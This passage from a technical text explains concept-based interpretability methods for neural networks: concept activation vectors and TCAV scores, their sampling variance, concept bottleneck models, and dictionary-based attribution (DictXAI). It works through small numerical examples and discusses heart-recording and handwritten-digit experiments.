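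The concept must also have a clear place in the causal model. Diet qualifies if someone can specify how changing it would alter weight and blood pressure. Stripes would require a model of how adding them to an animal changes every pixel value in the image.

### Concept activation vectors

A neural network's internal layers may represent a concept that no input column records. Wenkmann and Garreau (2026), in *On the Variability of Concept Activation Vectors*, analyse a method that Kim and colleagues introduced in 2018 to test for this. The concept comes from examples:

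1. Collect inputs that show the concept, such as striped images, and random inputs from the training data.
2. Run both sets through the network up to a chosen layer and record the activations, which are the numbers that the layer outputs.
3. Train a linear classifier to separate the two sets of activations. The concept activation vector, v, is the direction perpendicular to the classifier's boundary that points towards the concept examples.
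4. For each input of a class, such as "zebra", calculate whether the class score rises as the activations move slightly along v.

If h is the part of the network up to the layer and g is the part from there to the class score, step 4 calculates the directional derivative

S(x) = ∇g(h(x)) · v,

where ∇g, the gradient, contains the slope of g for each activation.

Suppose that a layer has only two activations, a1 and a2, that the zebra score is g = 3·a1 − a1·a2, and that the vector for "striped" is v = (0.6, 0.8). The gradient is (3 − a2, −a1), which gives the following results for four zebra images:

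| Image | Activations | Gradient | S |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 1) | (2, −1) | 0.4 |
| B | (2, 1) | (2, −2) | −0.4 |
| C | (1, 0) | (3, −1) | 1.0 |
| D | (0.5, 2) | (1, −0.5) | 0.2 |

For image A, S = 2 × 0.6 − 1 × 0.8 = 0.4. The TCAV (testing with concept activation vectors) score is the share of images with a positive S, which here is 3/4, or 0.75.

A score near 0.5 means the concept has no consistent effect. The effect could be weak everywhere, or strongly positive for half of the images and strongly negative for the other half. A flat PD curve is ambiguous in the same way. Here, a plot of the individual values of S would distinguish the two cases.

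The derivative also describes only a small step. If the activations of image A move a distance t along v, its zebra score is 2 + 0.4t − 0.48t². The score rises at first, but at t = 1 it is 1.92, below its starting value of 2. Plotting the score against t gives an ICE curve for a direction inside the network. However, t measures distance between activations, not the amount of striping, and there may be no image that produces the activations at t = 1.

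The method requires access to the network's internals and a set of examples. Wenkmann and Garreau apply it to images and also to a neural network for tabular data, where the concept is being female.

### How stable the vectors are

The vector depends on which random examples the analyst draws. Wenkmann and Garreau warn that a TCAV score could be 0.7 in one run and 0.5 in the next, which could lead to contradictory conclusions. They prove, under some technical conditions, that the variance of the vector falls in proportion to 1/N, where N is the number of random examples. Their experiments on images, tables, text and multimodal data are consistent with this result.

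The TCAV score may remain unstable even when the vector is precise, because it depends only on the sign of S for each image. For example, if an image has the gradient (4, −3) and v = (0.6, 0.8), S is zero. If sampling noise tilts the vector to (0.61, 0.79), S is 0.07 and the image counts as positive, but if the noise tilts it to (0.59, 0.81), S is −0.07 and the image doesn't. A larger N makes the tilt smaller, but any tilt can flip the sign. Averaging the score over s separate runs reduces the variance in proportion to 1/s.

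A large sample also does not help if the random examples come from an unsuitable source. A simple way to compute the vector is to subtract the average activations of the random examples from those of the concept examples. Suppose the activations of the striped images average (3, 3). If those of the random images average (0, 3), the vector points along (1, 0), and image A has a sensitivity of 2. If the random images come from another collection and average (3, 0), the vector points along (0, 1), and the sensitivity is −1, which reverses the conclusion about stripes even though the network and the striped images are the same.

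Wenkmann and Garreau cite evidence of such problems in practice. Ramaswamy and colleagues (2023) found that different example sets for the same concept can produce very different vectors. Nicolson and colleagues (2025) found that a concept's vector is inconsistent between layers, mixes in related concepts and can depend on where the concept appears in the image.

Pahde and colleagues (2025) make the concept vector less sensitive to noise by looking for the direction that best tracks the concept's intensity, instead of the one that best separates two sets of examples. Crabbé and van der Schaar (2022) replace the vector with a region of activations, for concepts whose examples no straight boundary can separate from other examples. These changes can improve the estimate of what the layer represents, but the analyst still defines the concept by choosing examples.

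### Concept bottleneck models

A concept bottleneck model has named concepts built into it, so there is no need to search for them inside the network. Its first part predicts the concepts from the input, such as "striped" and "four-legged" from the pixels of a photograph. Its second part predicts the target from those concept values alone. Since the concepts are the inputs of the second part, PD, ICE and ALE plots work for them in the usual way.

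The approach needs concept labels for training, and it cannot explain an existing model that has no bottleneck. The plots also describe only the second part of the model. A PD curve for "striped" shows how the output changes with the predicted value of "striped", but not which pixels would have to change or whether the first part recognizes stripes correctly.

A concept outside the named set still cannot be plotted on an axis, and it can distort the curves of the named concepts. Suppose a model has to distinguish zebras from tigers using only the concepts "striped" and "four-legged". Colour would help, but it is not one of the named concepts. If training rewards accuracy on the final target, the first part of the model can learn to give "striped" a value of 0.9 for black-and-white animals and 0.8 for orange ones. The second part can then separate the two with a threshold at 0.85. The PD curve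 for "striped" will have a step at 0.85 that looks like an effect of stripes but is caused by colour.

### Concept dictionaries in the input domain

A proposal from October 2026 defines concepts as patterns over the input columns, so it needs neither internal activations nor a new model. Schnake, Schöppenthau and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Explainable AI through Model-Independent Concept Dictionaries*, start with a dictionary of such patterns, called atoms. Each atom d_j has one value for every input column. The method, DictXAI, then has three steps:

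1. Write the input x as a sum of a few atoms with coefficients α_j, plus a remainder d_0 for whatever the atoms do not cover: x = Σ α_j·d_j + d_0.
2. Feed this sum to f. It equals x exactly, so the prediction does not change.
3. Divide the credit for the prediction among the atoms. One way is to remove an atom and measure the change: R_j = f(x) − f(x − α_j·d_j).

In the four-pixel example, the dictionary could contain the striped pattern (0, 1, 0, 1). The image 0101 is this atom with a coefficient of about 1. Removing the atom leaves an almost black image, so the prediction falls from 1 to 0 and the stripe gets all the credit. With a dictionary of single pixels, each of the two white pixels would get a credit of 1, because removing either one destroys the pattern. The function f is the same in both cases, so the word "stripe" in the explanation comes from the dictionary.

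Changing the coefficient of an atom changes several columns at once, and the slope of the prediction is

∂f/∂α_j = d_j · ∇f(x).

This has the same form as the directional derivative for a concept activation vector, except that the direction is in the input columns rather than a hidden layer. An analyst could also draw an ICE curve for the atom by varying its coefficient over a grid. Schnake and colleagues report credits for each atom but do not plot such curves.

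Their strongest example is a neural network that classifies heart recordings by the width of the QRS complex, the spike in the signal when the heart's main chambers contract. Width depends on many time points together, so no single column records it. Schnake and colleagues used a dictionary of 300,000 waveforms that varied in width and other properties. The credits indicated that the network mainly detects wide complexes and predicts "narrow" when it finds none. If so, noise that hides the wide complexes should push predictions towards "narrow". Moderate noise did this, although the trend reversed at extreme levels. The network could therefore mistake a noisy recording from a patient with a wide complex for a normal one, which could be dangerous.

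In another test, Schnake and colleagues added artificial marks to every training image of the handwritten digit 6, so that a network could recognize the digit by its mark. They then removed the atoms that overlapped with the marks and trained new networks on the cleaned images. For the three types of mark, the new networks' accuracy came within 0.7 percentage points of that of a network trained on clean data. The experiment shows that atoms can isolate a mark precisely, but not that the method can discover one, because the researchers gave the procedure the marks' locations.

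DictXAI can plot concepts that span several columns, but only if they consist of patterns that add together. It suits mixtures of microbes, because the chemical spectrum of a mixture is approximately the sum of the spectra of its species, and each atom can be the measured spectrum of one species. It is a poor fit for BMI, because weight divided by the square of height is not a fixed pattern of weight and height. An atom that adds 10 kg and leaves height unchanged would work, but the analyst would again be choosing how to change BMI.

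General concepts also need many atoms. A single atom represents stripes of one width, angle and position, and covering the variations in images of only 28 × 28 pixels took about 10,000 atoms. Schnake and colleagues acknowledge that the number needed can grow exponentially with input size. No dictionary can represent a concept that leaves no trace in the columns, such as diet in a model that uses only age and dose, because every atom is a pattern over those columns.
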